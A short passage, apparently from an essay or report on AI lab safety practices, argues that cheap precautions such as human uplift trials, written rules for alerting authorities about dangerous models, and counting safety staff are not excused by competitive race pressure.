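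All three standards are easier to apply when a precaution is cheap and doesn't help a rival. Suppose a human uplift trial cost $5 million. Anthropic took in that much every 40 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The trial might also delay a release, which would cost far more, but a lab could run it on a nearly finished version or even after the launch. A written rule for warning the authorities about an unacceptably dangerous model would cost less than the trial, and OpenAI told the institute it had no such rule. Counting the safety staff wouldn't slow anyone down either. Fear of losing the race can explain why a lab tests for three weeks instead of six months, but it is a poor reason to skip these steps.
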